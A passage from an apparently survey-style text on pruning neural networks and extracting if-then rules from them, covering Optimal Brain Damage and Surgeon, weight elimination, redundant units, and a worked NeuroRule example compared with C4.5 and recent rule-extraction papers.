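The first was a puzzle from research on how people learn categories. Seven features describe each of a set of toy trains, and the task is to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. Two simple rules each do this perfectly. One is that eastbound trains have a long car and a triangular load, and the other is that they have an open car or white wheels. A trained network with all seven inputs used nearly all of them, because six of the features are at least partly correlated with the answer. When the program pruned the inputs down to two, it ended with one of the two correct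 pairs in all 100 runs. Only 2 of the 21 possible pairs are correct, so random removal would succeed 9.5 percent of the time. Other pruning procedures tested succeeded 50 to 90 percent of the time.

In the multiplexor problem, two of the six inputs select which of the other four the output should copy. In 17 percent of runs, a standard network with four hidden units failed to learn this within 1,000 passes through the training set. A network that started with eight hidden units and was pruned to four never failed. Its median training time, including pruning, was 45 passes, compared with 52 for the standard network. But a pass takes about twice as much calculation with eight hidden units as with four, so pruning probably saved no computing time.

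The last problem used ten training sets of 20 random inputs, each paired with a random output, with 100 runs of each kind of network per set. Standard networks with two hidden units failed in 17 percent of runs, and networks pruned from six hidden units to two failed in 8.3 percent. Pruning reduced failures on nine of the ten sets. On the tenth, the pruned networks failed 55 times, compared with 38 for the standard networks, and those 55 made up most of the pruned networks' 83 failures overall.

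Only the train problem has much to do with understanding a network. The multiplexor and random-mapping results show that learning with spare units and removing them later is easier than learning with few units from the start. That finding is useful for training, but a random mapping has no underlying rule, so there is none to find in the pruned network.

### Scoring connections by curvature

Mozer and Smolensky mention that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for single connections. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, define the saliency of a weight as the increase in error when the weight is set to zero, which is the same idea as relevance. They estimate it differently. Since the slope is zero at the end of training, they use the curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from its trained value in either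 direction. If h is the curvature (the second derivative of the error) and w is the weight, then

saliency = h w² / 2

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5. A weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1, so pruning should remove it first even though it is ten times larger.

This formula rests on three assumptions. Training must have reached a minimum, so that the slope is zero. The error must rise roughly as a parabola over the whole distance from the trained weight to zero. Deleting several weights must raise the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone, which means that the effect of deleting one weight doesn't depend on which others are deleted.

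Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network for reading handwritten digits with 2,578 adjustable weights, many of them shared between connections. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and deleting weights at random raised it so much that the curve did not fit on the same graph. The formula predicted the error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30 percent of the weights. After that, the actual error rose faster than predicted because large weights and interactions between weights became more important. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60 percent, with almost no loss of performance on either the training set or new digits.

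They also used saliency to redesign an earlier network by hand. Their charts showed that several large groups of weights were expendable, and they cut out an entire layer, which halved the number of weights. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on new digits, but the network misread fewer of the new digits than before. This is a problem for both saliency and relevance, because they predict the increase in error rather than the number of cases a network will get wrong, so someone who wants a network that is right on 95 percent of cases still has to count its mistakes.

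Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that weights don't compensate for each other. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, asks how much the error would rise if the program set one weight to zero and moved all the others to the best positions for making up the loss. This requires the Hessian, a table H with the curvature for each weight on its diagonal and an entry elsewhere for each pair of weights, showing how strongly the two interact. The saliency of weight q is

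saliency = w² / (2 [H⁻¹]qq)

where [H⁻¹]qq is the diagonal entry for that weight in the inverse of the table. If no two weights interact, this entry is simply 1/h, and the formula becomes the one in *Optimal Brain Damage*.

Suppose two weights are both 1 and carry nearly the same signal, so that the Hessian has a curvature of 1 for each weight and an entry of 0.9 for the pair. *Optimal Brain Damage* gives each weight a saliency of 0.5. The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are about 5.26, so Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each weight a saliency of about 0.095. When it deletes one weight, it raises the other from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the lost signal without retraining.

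In a small network, the choice of pruning method can determine whether the network still works afterwards. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights on "A or B but not both" and used three methods to choose one weight to delete. In their main example, deleting either the smallest weight or the one with the lowest *Optimal Brain Damage* score caused damage that retraining could not repair. Optimal Brain Surgeon selected a weight the network could do without from every starting point they tried.

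They then pruned networks for the MONKS problems, the artificial classification tests that Towell and Shavlik also used. Other researchers had trained the original networks with a mild pressure towards small weights.

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Accuracy on test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 ("exactly two of six") | 39 | 15 | 100% |
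| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

None of these cuts reduced accuracy, so the deleted weights were unnecessary. On a larger task, converting English text to pronunciation, the method reduced a network from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with some retraining during pruning, and the error on new text fell by about a tenth.

According to Hassibi and Stork, the method can "in some cases enable rule extraction". They write that the pruned network is simple enough for methods such as Towell and Shavlik's to recover the logical rules behind the data, but they give no extracted rules. Those methods may not work here, because Towell and Shavlik considered their M-of-N method unsuitable for networks that start from random weights. A network with four weights should be readable without any special method, but one with 15 may not be.

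The full table is also very large. Le Cun and colleagues had rejected it because it would have 6.5 million entries for a network with about 2,600 adjustable weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries.

### Making weights shrink during training

Training can penalize every weight from the start, rather than leaving the choice of what to remove until afterwards. David Rumelhart proposed this in 1987. Training then minimizes the usual error plus a penalty for the size of the network, so weights shrink towards zero if they don't reduce the error enough to offset their penalty. Pratt and Hanson compared two such penalties in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* in 1988.

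Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, worked out Rumelhart's version in detail. The cost of a weight w is

λ × (w/w₀)² / (1 + (w/w₀)²)

where w₀ sets the scale for what counts as a large weight, and λ sets how much size matters compared with error. A weight a tenth of w₀ costs about 0.01λ, a weight equal to w₀ costs 0.5λ, and a weight ten times w₀ costs 0.99λ. Because the cost levels off at λ, the penalty roughly counts the large weights and doesn't punish a useful weight for being very large.

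Setting λ is difficult. If it is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, all the weights go to zero. The right value also changes during training. Weigend and colleagues start λ at zero and raise it slowly while the error is falling or already low enough. They lower it slightly if the error starts to rise, and cut it by a tenth if the error is also above its long-term average. When they used this method to train a network with five hidden units to predict exchange rates, only one or two of the units remained. They report that the remaining weights made it fairly clear which inputs mattered.

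Mozer and Smolensky decided against these penalties because, in their experience, training often got stuck in a compromise that satisfied neither the error term nor the penalty. They also wanted an explicit score for each unit, which a penalty doesn't provide.

### Units that duplicate each other

All methods that score units one at a time have trouble with duplicates. Suppose the 16-case example had a third hidden unit, so that two units compute "A and B" and one detects the all-off case. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives a weight of 1 from each hidden unit. When A and B are both on, the two copies together send 2, but 1 would be enough. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the output, so each has a relevance of zero, while the all-off unit is needed for one case.

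A program that removed the two least relevant units at once would therefore delete both copies of the rule and keep the exception. Accuracy would fall from 100 percent to 75 percent, whereas removing a different pair would leave the network right on 15 of the 16 cases.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the output unit's threshold is 1.5, and the exception unit's weight is 2. This network gives the same answers as the first, but now it needs both copies to turn the output on. The table shows the number of wrong answers after each removal, without retraining:

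| What is missing | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the rule unit | 0 | 4 |
| Both copies | 4 | 4 |
| The exception unit | 1 | 1 |

With the higher threshold, both copies look more important than the exception unit, so pruning would remove the exception unit first. But one copy is still unnecessary, because the other could have the same effect alone if its weight rose from 1 to 2.

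Reed and Marks (1999), in *Pruning Algorithms*, give a more extreme example of hidden redundancy, in which two units have strong but opposite effects that cancel at the output. Removing both would change nothing, but removing either one alone does a lot of damage, so pruning keeps both. They also point out that any removal may invalidate the scores of the remaining units.

Removing one unit at a time and measuring again solves the problem with the lower threshold. After one copy is removed, the relevance of the other rises from zero wrong answers to four, and the exception unit becomes the next one to remove. This is one reason skeletonization works in a loop. Deleting many low-scoring parts at once is faster, but it risks removing every copy of something the network needs.

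With the higher threshold, retraining can restore the accuracy lost to pruning, but it may also change what the remaining units do. If the program deletes the exception unit and then retrains the network, the two remaining units are enough to relearn the whole task. One of the former copies of "A and B" may become the new exception unit. The smaller network would then be right on all 16 cases, but anyone who used it to work out what that unit did in the original network would get the wrong answer.

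A program can deal with duplicates more directly by checking whether two units are always on and off together, deleting one, and adding its outgoing weights to the other's. This works at both thresholds. Optimal Brain Surgeon does something similar for single weights, using the entries for pairs in its table. With the penalty that Weigend and colleagues use, whether training keeps two weights that carry the same signal depends on how large their sum has to be. If they have to add up to w₀, the penalty is 0.4λ for two equal weights and 0.5λ for a single weight, so training keeps both. If they have to add up to 2w₀, the penalty is λ for two equal weights and 0.8λ for a single weight, so dropping one gives a lower penalty.

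Even careful one-at-a-time removal is greedy. It takes the best next step without looking further ahead, so it can stop at a network that is small but not the smallest. Reed and Marks give an example in which a simple algorithm pruned a network from 671 weights to 12. The network had been deliberately overtrained on only 31 points, and pruning made the winding boundary between the two classes much smoother. After more training, the network nearly ignored one of its two inputs, and Reed and Marks say a better method could have reached a network with two weights. Trying every combination would find the smallest network that works, but 40 hidden units have about a trillion subsets.

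Pruning may also remove only redundant parts and leave the network's answers unchanged. Reed and Marks count this as a limitation, because a network that generalizes badly will still do so after pruning. But it helps someone who wants to understand the original network, because the smaller network makes the same mistakes.

### One task, several skeletons

The train problem shows that pruning doesn't always lead to the same result. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, but some ended with "long car" and "triangular load", and others with "open car" and "white wheels". Mozer and Smolensky counted both as successes, which is reasonable if the aim is to find a shortest rule for the task.

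But someone who saw only one of these skeletons couldn't know about the other. The two rules agree on every train in the training set but can disagree on a new one. For example, a train with a long car and a triangular load, but no open cars or white wheels, is eastbound under one rule and westbound under the other. Neither rule describes the network before pruning, which used nearly all seven features and might classify that train either way.

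Gorban and colleagues report the same thing from practical work. They remove one element at a time and retrain, stopping when retraining can no longer bring the error back to zero. After about ten years of building expert systems this way, they write that networks with the same initial architecture "often lead to different decision rules". They give no figures for how often, and they don't regard it as a flaw. They treat the sets of rules as competing alternatives, and a person can combine the best parts of several. This suggests pruning several networks from different starting weights and comparing the results as a precaution. A feature that appears in every pruned network is probably necessary, though no feature does so in the train problem.

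*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (2022), a forum post from a research sprint of a week and a half, argues that successful networks should share a skeleton, meaning the weights and units whose removal would badly damage performance. The argument relies on a conjecture that all the best settings of a large network's weights belong to one connected region, the "Rashomon ridge". If so, a network could change into any other equally good network in many tiny steps without ever getting worse. The team reasoned that such small steps could not replace one mechanism with another, so all the networks on the ridge should have the same mechanism, and pruning should expose it.

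In one experiment, researchers trained two networks to sort small color photographs into ten classes. They continued training with a penalty on the total size of the weights, trying several strengths, and then deleted every weight whose size was below a threshold, with little loss of accuracy. There is no standard way to compare the insides of two networks, so they compared how the networks responded to images of handwritten digits, which neither had seen. The networks had no correct answer to give for these images, so similar responses would suggest similar mechanisms.

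Pruning did not clearly bring the two families of networks closer together, although nearly all pairs had a similarity above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of responses. The team concluded that at least one of their assumptions was wrong. The result is weak evidence against a shared skeleton, because it comes from only two original networks and an indirect measure of similarity.

The argument has a more serious problem, which the post calls the "multi-skeletal" model. A network might contain two separate mechanisms and shift gradually from one to the other. The team thought this unlikely in a fully trained network, because a network with a second mechanism in reserve could still improve. A commenter replied that unused units could become a second mechanism and gradually replace the first.

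The train problem is a simple case of this. A network could have one hidden unit for each of the two rules and an output that depends on a weighted average of the two units. Both units give the same answer for every train in the training set, so the average is the same whatever the weights. We can therefore shift all the weight from the first rule to the second in steps as small as we like, and the network stays right on every training case. It can't improve at any point, so the team's reason for dismissing such networks doesn't apply. The two ends of this path have entirely different skeletons, one with "long car" and "triangular load" and the other with "open car" and "white wheels".

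## From a pruned network to written rules: a complete example

Mozer and Smolensky stopped once they had a smaller network. Hassibi and Stork thought their pruned networks would yield logical rules but did not write any down. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) trained a network, pruned it for as long as its accuracy stayed above 90 percent, and turned what remained into a few if-then rules. Their main example uses artificial data, so we know the true rule and can check the extracted rules against it.

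### The task and its coding

The task, which they call Function 2, sorts imaginary people into Group A and Group B. Each person has nine attributes, including education, make of car and size of loan, but only age and salary determine the group:

| Age | Salary range for Group A |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 and over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

Everyone else belongs to Group B. Ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and salaries from 20,000 to 150,000. Another attribute, commission, is zero for people who earn 75,000 or more and between 10,000 and 75,000 for the rest.

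Lu and colleagues converted the nine attributes into 86 inputs that are either on or off. Salary has six inputs. A salary under 25,000 switches on one of them, a salary from 25,000 to 50,000 switches on two, and so on in steps of 25,000. In this scheme, called thermometer coding, each input is on when the salary is at least a certain amount, such as 50,000. Age works the same way in steps of ten years. All seven commission inputs are off for someone without a commission. An 87th input is always on and serves as a threshold.

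Every boundary in the true function falls exactly on one of these steps, so the network never has to learn whether a limit lies at 98,000 or 100,000. This makes the task easier than it would be with the raw numbers.

### Pruning from 386 connections to 17

The network started with four hidden units and two output units, one for each group. Training minimized the error plus a penalty on the weights:

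ε₁ Σ βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ Σ w²

The first sum is the penalty that Weigend and colleagues used to push small weights towards zero, with β in place of 1/w₀². The second sum keeps weights from becoming very large, because it continues to grow after the first has levelled off. For example, doubling a weight from 5 to 10 quadruples its term in the second sum but hardly changes the first. Both effects matter because the pruning test depends only on the size of the weights.

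For a connection from an input to a hidden unit, the test multiplies the connection's weight w by the weight v from that hidden unit to each output. The program removes the connection if, for both outputs,

|v × w| ≤ 4η₂

Here η₂ is the extra error that a cut may cause, and η₁ is the largest error the network may already have on a case that counts as correct. Their sum must be less than 0.5.

The 4 is there because an output unit's activity changes by at most a quarter of any change in its sum. Suppose η₁ is 0.35 and η₂ is 0.1, so the limit is 4η₂ = 0.4. A connection with w = 0.2 leads to a hidden unit with v = 1.5, so the product is 0.3. Removing the connection changes the hidden unit's activity by at most 0.2, the sum at the output by at most 0.3, and the output itself by at most 0.075. An output that was within 0.35 of its target is still within 0.425, so the answer stays the same. The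 program can also remove a connection from a hidden unit to an output if its weight is at most 4η₂, because a hidden unit's activity never exceeds 1 in size.

This guarantee covers removing one connection at a time. In each round, the program removes every connection that passes the test, and the small effects can add up, so it retrains the network after every round. If no connection passes, it removes the input connection with the smallest product anyway. It stops when retraining can no longer bring accuracy back to the required level. A small product shows that a connection is safe to remove, but the network may not need every connection with a large product, for the reasons Mozer and Smolensky gave for measuring relevance instead.

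Lu and colleagues report that pruning reduced the network from 386 connections to 17. (Their own formula gives 356 for a network of this size.) One hidden unit disappeared, and only seven inputs still had a connection:

| Input | On when | Hidden units it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | salary is at least 125,000 | 1 |
| 2 | salary is at least 100,000 | 2 |
| 4 | salary is at least 50,000 | 3 |
| 5 | salary is at least 25,000 | 3 |
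| 13 | commission is above zero | 1, 3 |
| 15 | age is at least 60 | 1, 3 |
| 17 | age is at least 40 | 1, 2, 3 |

The paper says at one point that input 17 is on for people under 40, but the paper's coding and rules only make sense if it is on for people aged 40 or over.

The input for a salary of at least 75,000 is missing, although the true function needs that boundary for two of its three age groups. The network uses commission instead, which gives the same information in this data.

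The pruned network was right on 96.3 percent of the training cases, well above the 90 percent limit. If the program followed its stopping rule, the next cut must have lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points, even after retraining.

### Turning activities into a table

Lu and colleagues write that a network with 17 connections is still very hard to put into words, partly because a hidden unit's activity can be any number from −1 to 1, so there is no finite list of states to describe. They solve this by rounding the activity values.

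The program starts a cluster centered on the hidden unit's activity on the first training case. It adds the activity on each later case to the nearest cluster if that cluster is within a set distance, here 0.6, and otherwise starts a new one. The program then replaces every activity with the average of its cluster and checks the network's accuracy again. If accuracy has fallen too far, the program repeats the process with a smaller distance.

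In this network, a distance of 0.6 was small enough to preserve accuracy. The first hidden unit ended up with three values (−1, 0 and 1), the second with two (0 and 1), and the third with three (−1, 0.24 and 1). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and the program can calculate the output for each. The table shows the activity of the Group A output, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Unit 3 at −1 | Unit 3 at 0.24 | Unit 3 at 1 |
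|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | **1.00** | **0.93** | 0.11 |
| −1 | 1 | **0.92** | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | **0.89** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the five combinations in bold lead to Group A, and three rules cover them:

- Unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at −1.
- Unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 1 and unit 3 is at −1.
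- Unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at 0.24.

No output in the table is close to 0.5, so the rounding doesn't leave any combination in doubt.

### From inputs to hidden units, and substitution

The next step is to find which inputs produce the hidden values that appear in these rules. A unit with five inputs has 32 on-off patterns, but many of them can't occur. Nobody is at least 60 without being at least 40, for example. If we also use the link between salary and commission, only 12 patterns are possible for the third hidden unit. Lu and colleagues obtained these rules:

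| Hidden unit | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | commission above zero |
| 1 | −1 | no commission, salary under 125,000, age 40 to 59 |
| 2 | 0 | salary under 100,000, age under 40 |
| 2 | 1 | salary at least 100,000, or age at least 40 |
| 3 | −1 | no commission |
| 3 | −1 | salary at least 25,000, age at least 60 |
| 3 | 0.24 | commission above zero, salary at least 50,000, age under 40 |
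| 3 | 0.24 | commission above zero, salary under 25,000, age at least 60 |

The last step is to replace each hidden value with the input conditions that produce it, so that the rules no longer mention hidden units. The first output rule needs unit 2 at 0, which means a salary under 100,000 and an age under 40. It also needs unit 3 at −1, which means either no commission, or a salary of at least 25,000 and an age of at least 60. The first option gives a usable rule, but the second contradicts the requirement that age be under 40, so the program discards it.

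The same procedure turns the second output rule into two rules and the third into one. Lu and colleagues print the result as four rules for Group A, with Group B as the default:

| Rule | Salary | Commission | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 100,000 | none | 40 or under |
| 2 | at least 25,000 | above zero | 60 or over |
| 3 | under 125,000 | none | 40 to 60 |
| 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 | (no condition) | under 40 |

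To compare the rules with the true function, we can read "no commission" as "salary at least 75,000". Rule 3 then covers salaries from 75,000 to 125,000 for the middle age group, and rule 2 covers 25,000 to 75,000 for the oldest. For people under 40, rule 1 covers 75,000 to 100,000 and rule 4 covers the whole range from 50,000 to 100,000. The rules match the true function except at values exactly on a boundary.

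Rule 1 is unnecessary, because rule 4 covers everyone rule 1 covers except people aged exactly 40, and rule 3 covers them. The overlap seems to come from a condition missing from the printed version of rule 4. By substitution, rule 4 also requires a commission above zero, which would limit it to salaries from 50,000 to 75,000 and stop it overlapping with rule 1. The omission does no harm, and it means three rules would be enough, one for each line of the true function.

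The match depends on the link between commission and salary. A 45-year-old who earned 80,000 and received a commission would belong to Group A under the true function, but none of the four rules would apply. This data can't include such a person. Someone who read the rules without knowing about the link would wrongly conclude that commission helps decide the group.

### Are the missed training cases noise?

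The pruned network was right on 96.3 percent of the training cases and 100 percent of the test cases. Networks usually do worse on new cases, so the higher test accuracy needs an explanation.

The likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues generated the training data with a perturbation of 5 percent. In its original design, the data generator first assigns each person to a group using the exact numbers. It then randomly shifts each number by up to 2.5 percent of its range in either direction, which is 1.5 years for age and 3,250 for salary. A 30-year-old who earns 51,000 belongs to Group A but may appear in the data with a salary of 49,000 and the label A, in which case the true function would misclassify that person.

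The average shift is 1.25 percent of the range, so each boundary puts about 1.25 percent of the people it applies to on the wrong side. Over all the boundaries in Function 2, we estimate that this adds up to about 39 errors in 1,000 cases. The four rules should make slightly fewer, about 31, because commission still separates salaries above and below 75,000 after a shift. The pruned network made 37 errors.

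The test score supports the same conclusion. Even the true function would miss around 4 percent of perturbed cases, so a perfect score suggests that the test data were not perturbed. If so, a network that gets all 1,000 clean cases right very probably disagrees with the true function on fewer than 3 cases in 1,000. At most a few of the 37 training errors could then be real mistakes.

This evidence is good but indirect. Lu and colleagues don't list the missed cases, say whether they perturbed the test data, or discuss why the training score is lower. They also don't report fidelity, the share of cases on which the pruned network agrees with the original. They do say their networks were more accurate on the training data before pruning. For Function 2, the extra accuracy probably came from memorizing shifted cases. If so, the rules would describe the task extremely well but the original network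 slightly less well.

### Function 4, where the rules only resemble the truth

Function 4 adds education, with levels from 0 to 4, and the 90 percent limit has a clear effect on the result. The true rule for Group A is:

| Age | Education | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 or 1 | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| Under 40 | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 1 to 3 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 0 or 4 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
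| 60 and over | 0 or 1 | 25,000 to 75,000 |
| 60 and over | 2 to 4 | 50,000 to 100,000 |

Pruning continued until the network was right on only 90.6 percent of the training cases, and it scored 92.9 percent on the test cases. Lu and colleagues extracted five rules from it and tried them on 10,000 new cases. The last column compares each rule with the true function:

| Rule for Group A | Cases it applies to | Correct | Who it wrongly includes |
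|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40 to 59, education 0 or 1, salary 75,000 to 100,000 | 239 | 100% | nobody |
| Age under 60, education 2 to 4, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 1,463 | 92.3% | ages 40 to 59 with education 4 and a salary under 75,000 |
| Age under 60, education 0 or 1, salary 50,000 to 75,000 | 503 | 78.3% | ages 40 to 59 with education 0 |
| Age 60 or over, education 0 or 1, salary under 75,000 | 597 | 89.4% | salaries under 25,000 |
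| Age 60 or over, education 2 to 4, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 802 | 100% | nobody |

These percentages leave out the people in Group A whom no rule covers. The rules miss everyone under 40 with education 0 or 1 and a salary between 25,000 and 50,000. They also miss everyone aged 40 to 59 with education 0 or 4 and a salary between 100,000 and 125,000. Given how the data is generated, these two groups make up about 5 percent of the population, compared with about 3 percent whom the rules wrongly place in Group A.

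So the errors are concentrated in a few groups of people, for whom the rules are always wrong. For example, the rules misclassify every young person with little education and a salary of 40,000, even though overall accuracy is above 90 percent.

Lu and colleagues attribute the inexact rules to the accuracy of the pruned network and expect a more accurate network to give better ones. They write that the limit can be set higher where accuracy matters, but pruning would then remove fewer connections and the rules might be more complex. They call this trade-off "one of the design issues". They report only the 90 percent setting, so we can't tell how many rules a 95 percent limit would have required.

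### The comparison with C4.5

Lu and colleagues compared their results with those of C4.5, the decision-tree program that Craven and Shavlik also used. They left out two of the ten available functions because those two put almost everyone in the same group.

| Function | Test cases: pruned network | Test cases: C4.5 | Training cases: pruned network | Training cases: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
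| 2 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 96.8% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 7 | 91.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 90.9% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 94.4% |

The pruned networks did better on the test cases for three functions, C4.5 did better for four, and they tied on one. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than those from decision trees. The paper's later description of the two as "comparable" is fairer. In all four functions where C4.5 did better, pruning stopped between 90 and 92 percent, so the limit may be why the networks did worse.

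The network produced fewer rules than C4.5. For Function 2, C4.5 produced 18 rules and the network produced 4. For Function 4, C4.5 produced 20 and the network produced 5. But C4.5's totals include rules for Group B, which the network's list handles with a default. Counting only the rules for Group A, C4.5 produced 8 rules to the network's 4 for Function 2, and 10 to the network's 5 for Function 4.

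Several of the extra rules seem to fit noise. One of C4.5's rules for Function 2 puts people under 52 in Group A if they earn between 125,706 and 127,088, just past the true limit of 125,000. Another of its rules, for Function 4, uses the make of car.

C4.5 also had a harder task than the network. Cut-offs such as 98,469 show that it worked with the raw numbers, while the network received salaries already divided at the correct boundaries. This difference in coding may explain part of the difference in rule counts. Running C4.5 on the same 86 inputs would have shown whether it does.

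### Splitting a unit that has too many inputs

The method works on Function 2 because no hidden unit kept more than five inputs. A unit with 20 inputs could have about a million input patterns to go through.

When a unit has too many inputs, Lu and colleagues train another network to imitate it. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs and its activities form three clusters. The new network has the same 20 inputs, a new hidden layer, and three outputs, one for each cluster. For each training case, the target is the cluster that the original unit's activity fell into. The program trains and prunes this network like the first one, then extracts rules from it. If pruning leaves three hidden units with five inputs each, there are 32 input patterns to examine for each unit instead of a million. If one of these units still has too many inputs, the program repeats the process for that unit. It stops when the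 units are small enough or when a new network no longer simplifies anything.

Most of the problems that Lu and colleagues had solved didn't need this step, but they mention a genetic classification task with 60 attributes that did. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, applied the method to data from molecular biology and signal processing and reported reasonably compact rules with high accuracy. Splitting can introduce errors because the new network only imitates the unit on the training cases. Any errors carry over into the final rules, and each further split can add more.

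Later methods kept most of this design. Kamruzzaman and Hasan (2010), in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks*, use the same penalty and also cluster the hidden activities. They start with one hidden unit, add more until the network performs well enough, and then prune the inputs.

### Extraction in 2025 and 2026: pruning the rules instead of the network

Many recent methods leave the network unchanged and prune the rules instead. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, do this for two medical classification tasks. They train an ordinary network and fit a decision tree to its predictions, much as TREPAN does. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, and they remove the rules that contribute little.

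| Data set | Network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569 cases, 30 measurements) | 94% | 89% with 14 rules | 92% with 4 rules |
| Diabetes | 77% | 72% with 31 rules | 73% with 8 rules |

They tried two main ways of choosing rules. One was to delete rules, first singly and then in pairs and threes, and measure accuracy again each time, which took 469 runs for the breast cancer rules. Deleting the most important rule for benign tumors lowered accuracy from 89 to 36 percent, while deleting any one of eight others didn't change it. Deleting three rules together raised accuracy to 92 percent. The other way was to calculate each rule's Shapley value, which is the average difference the rule makes when added to every possible combination of the others. The four rules with the highest values also reached 92 percent.

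The shorter list is more accurate because several rules in the compiled list can apply to the same case and give different answers, and deleting a bad rule removes the conflict. Rules in a decision tree can't conflict, since each case follows exactly one path.

The improvement may be partly luck. Alsowail and colleagues don't say which cases they used to choose the rules. Their reported accuracies rise during deletion in steps of about 0.6 percentage points, or one case in 171, and 171 is 30 percent of the 569 cases. This suggests that they chose the rules on the same held-out cases they used for the final score. An improvement from 89 to 92 percent would then be about five patients. They also define fidelity but give no figure for it, so it is unclear how well the four rules describe the network.

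On the diabetes data, a shortcut that chose 11 rules mainly by how important their features were in the decision tree gave an accuracy of 66 percent, six points below the full list.

*Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) applies a limit like that of Lu and colleagues to a list of rules. For each case, the program finds the most accurate rule that applies and gives it a point. It then deletes the rules with no points, then those with one point, and so on, as long as accuracy stays within a chosen fraction of the full list's. With a tolerance of 5 percent, accuracy could fall from 90 percent to 85.5 percent. This method tends to remove the rules that matter to the fewest cases first, including those for rare exceptions.

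If a list of rules has no default, some cases may match no rule. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracts rules from networks trained on Adult, a standard set of census records used to predict income. The networks were right on 84.3 to 84.6 percent of all test cases, and the rules were right on 84.5 to 87.2 percent of the cases they covered. These figures are not directly comparable, because the covered cases may be easier, but *Bern2Edge* takes them as confirmation that the rules are at least as good as the network on those cases. For the largest network, switching to the rules lowered total accuracy by 1.87 percentage points. On a second data set, from a gamma-ray telescope, the method needed 24 to 46 rules for an accuracy of 82.9 to 84.2 percent.

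Rules may be more accurate than the network when new cases differ from the training data. *NeuroRule* (2026), a different system with the same name, evolves lists of rules by trial and selection to imitate a network. On three clinical data sets, the rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on cases like those in training, but more accurate on cases unlike them. They were also usually more accurate than rules evolved directly from the data. The paper's explanation is that the network's answers are smoother targets than the original labels, which fits what Craven and Shavlik found with TREPAN.

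*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), which extracts rules for financial decisions, partly addresses the concern that different ways of pruning produce different rules. It compares pruning after training with a method that forces most weights to zero during training. The two methods kept exactly the same features on three data sets (six on one and three on each of the others) and nearly the same twelve on the fourth. The paper concludes that its rules mostly reflect the data, not the pruning method. However, this comparison covers only the features, and two sets of rules can use the same features with different cut-offs and combinations.

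Counting features can also mislead when it is used to measure their importance. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) translates networks into logic programs and reports rule accuracies of 92.6 to 94 percent across five network designs. It measures a feature's importance by how often the feature occurs in the rules. In the four rules for Function 2, three of the eleven attribute mentions are of commission, which the true function doesn't use.

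*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a network's internal features without trying to replace the whole network. It looks for a rule for when each learned feature is active, which resembles the step from inputs to hidden units in Function 2. Lu and colleagues required their rules for that step to fit every training case, but the rules in this paper can be incomplete. One feature was active for 15,294 people, and a rule describing unmarried people with limited capital gains and less than a certain level of education covered 76 percent of them. For another feature, the best rule covered 45 percent.

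Another approach is to design the network so that its rules can be read directly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) uses a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. In this logic, "A and B" has the value A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative. A unit with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1 can calculate this exactly, so if every unit has a suitable form, the network is already a formula. The method approximates any other units and measures how close the result is. The paper argues that extracting rules after ordinary training always leaves some difference between the rules and the network. But an exact formula for a large network may still be too long to read.

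Checking a finished list of rules is also difficult. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether a set of rules is consistent, or whether it covers every case, is at least as hard as checking a single rule against the network. No known method solves these problems, or the ones Golea studied, quickly in every case. The check is easy for Function 2 because coding the numbers leaves only six salary bands and three age groups.

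## How much accuracy a simpler model costs

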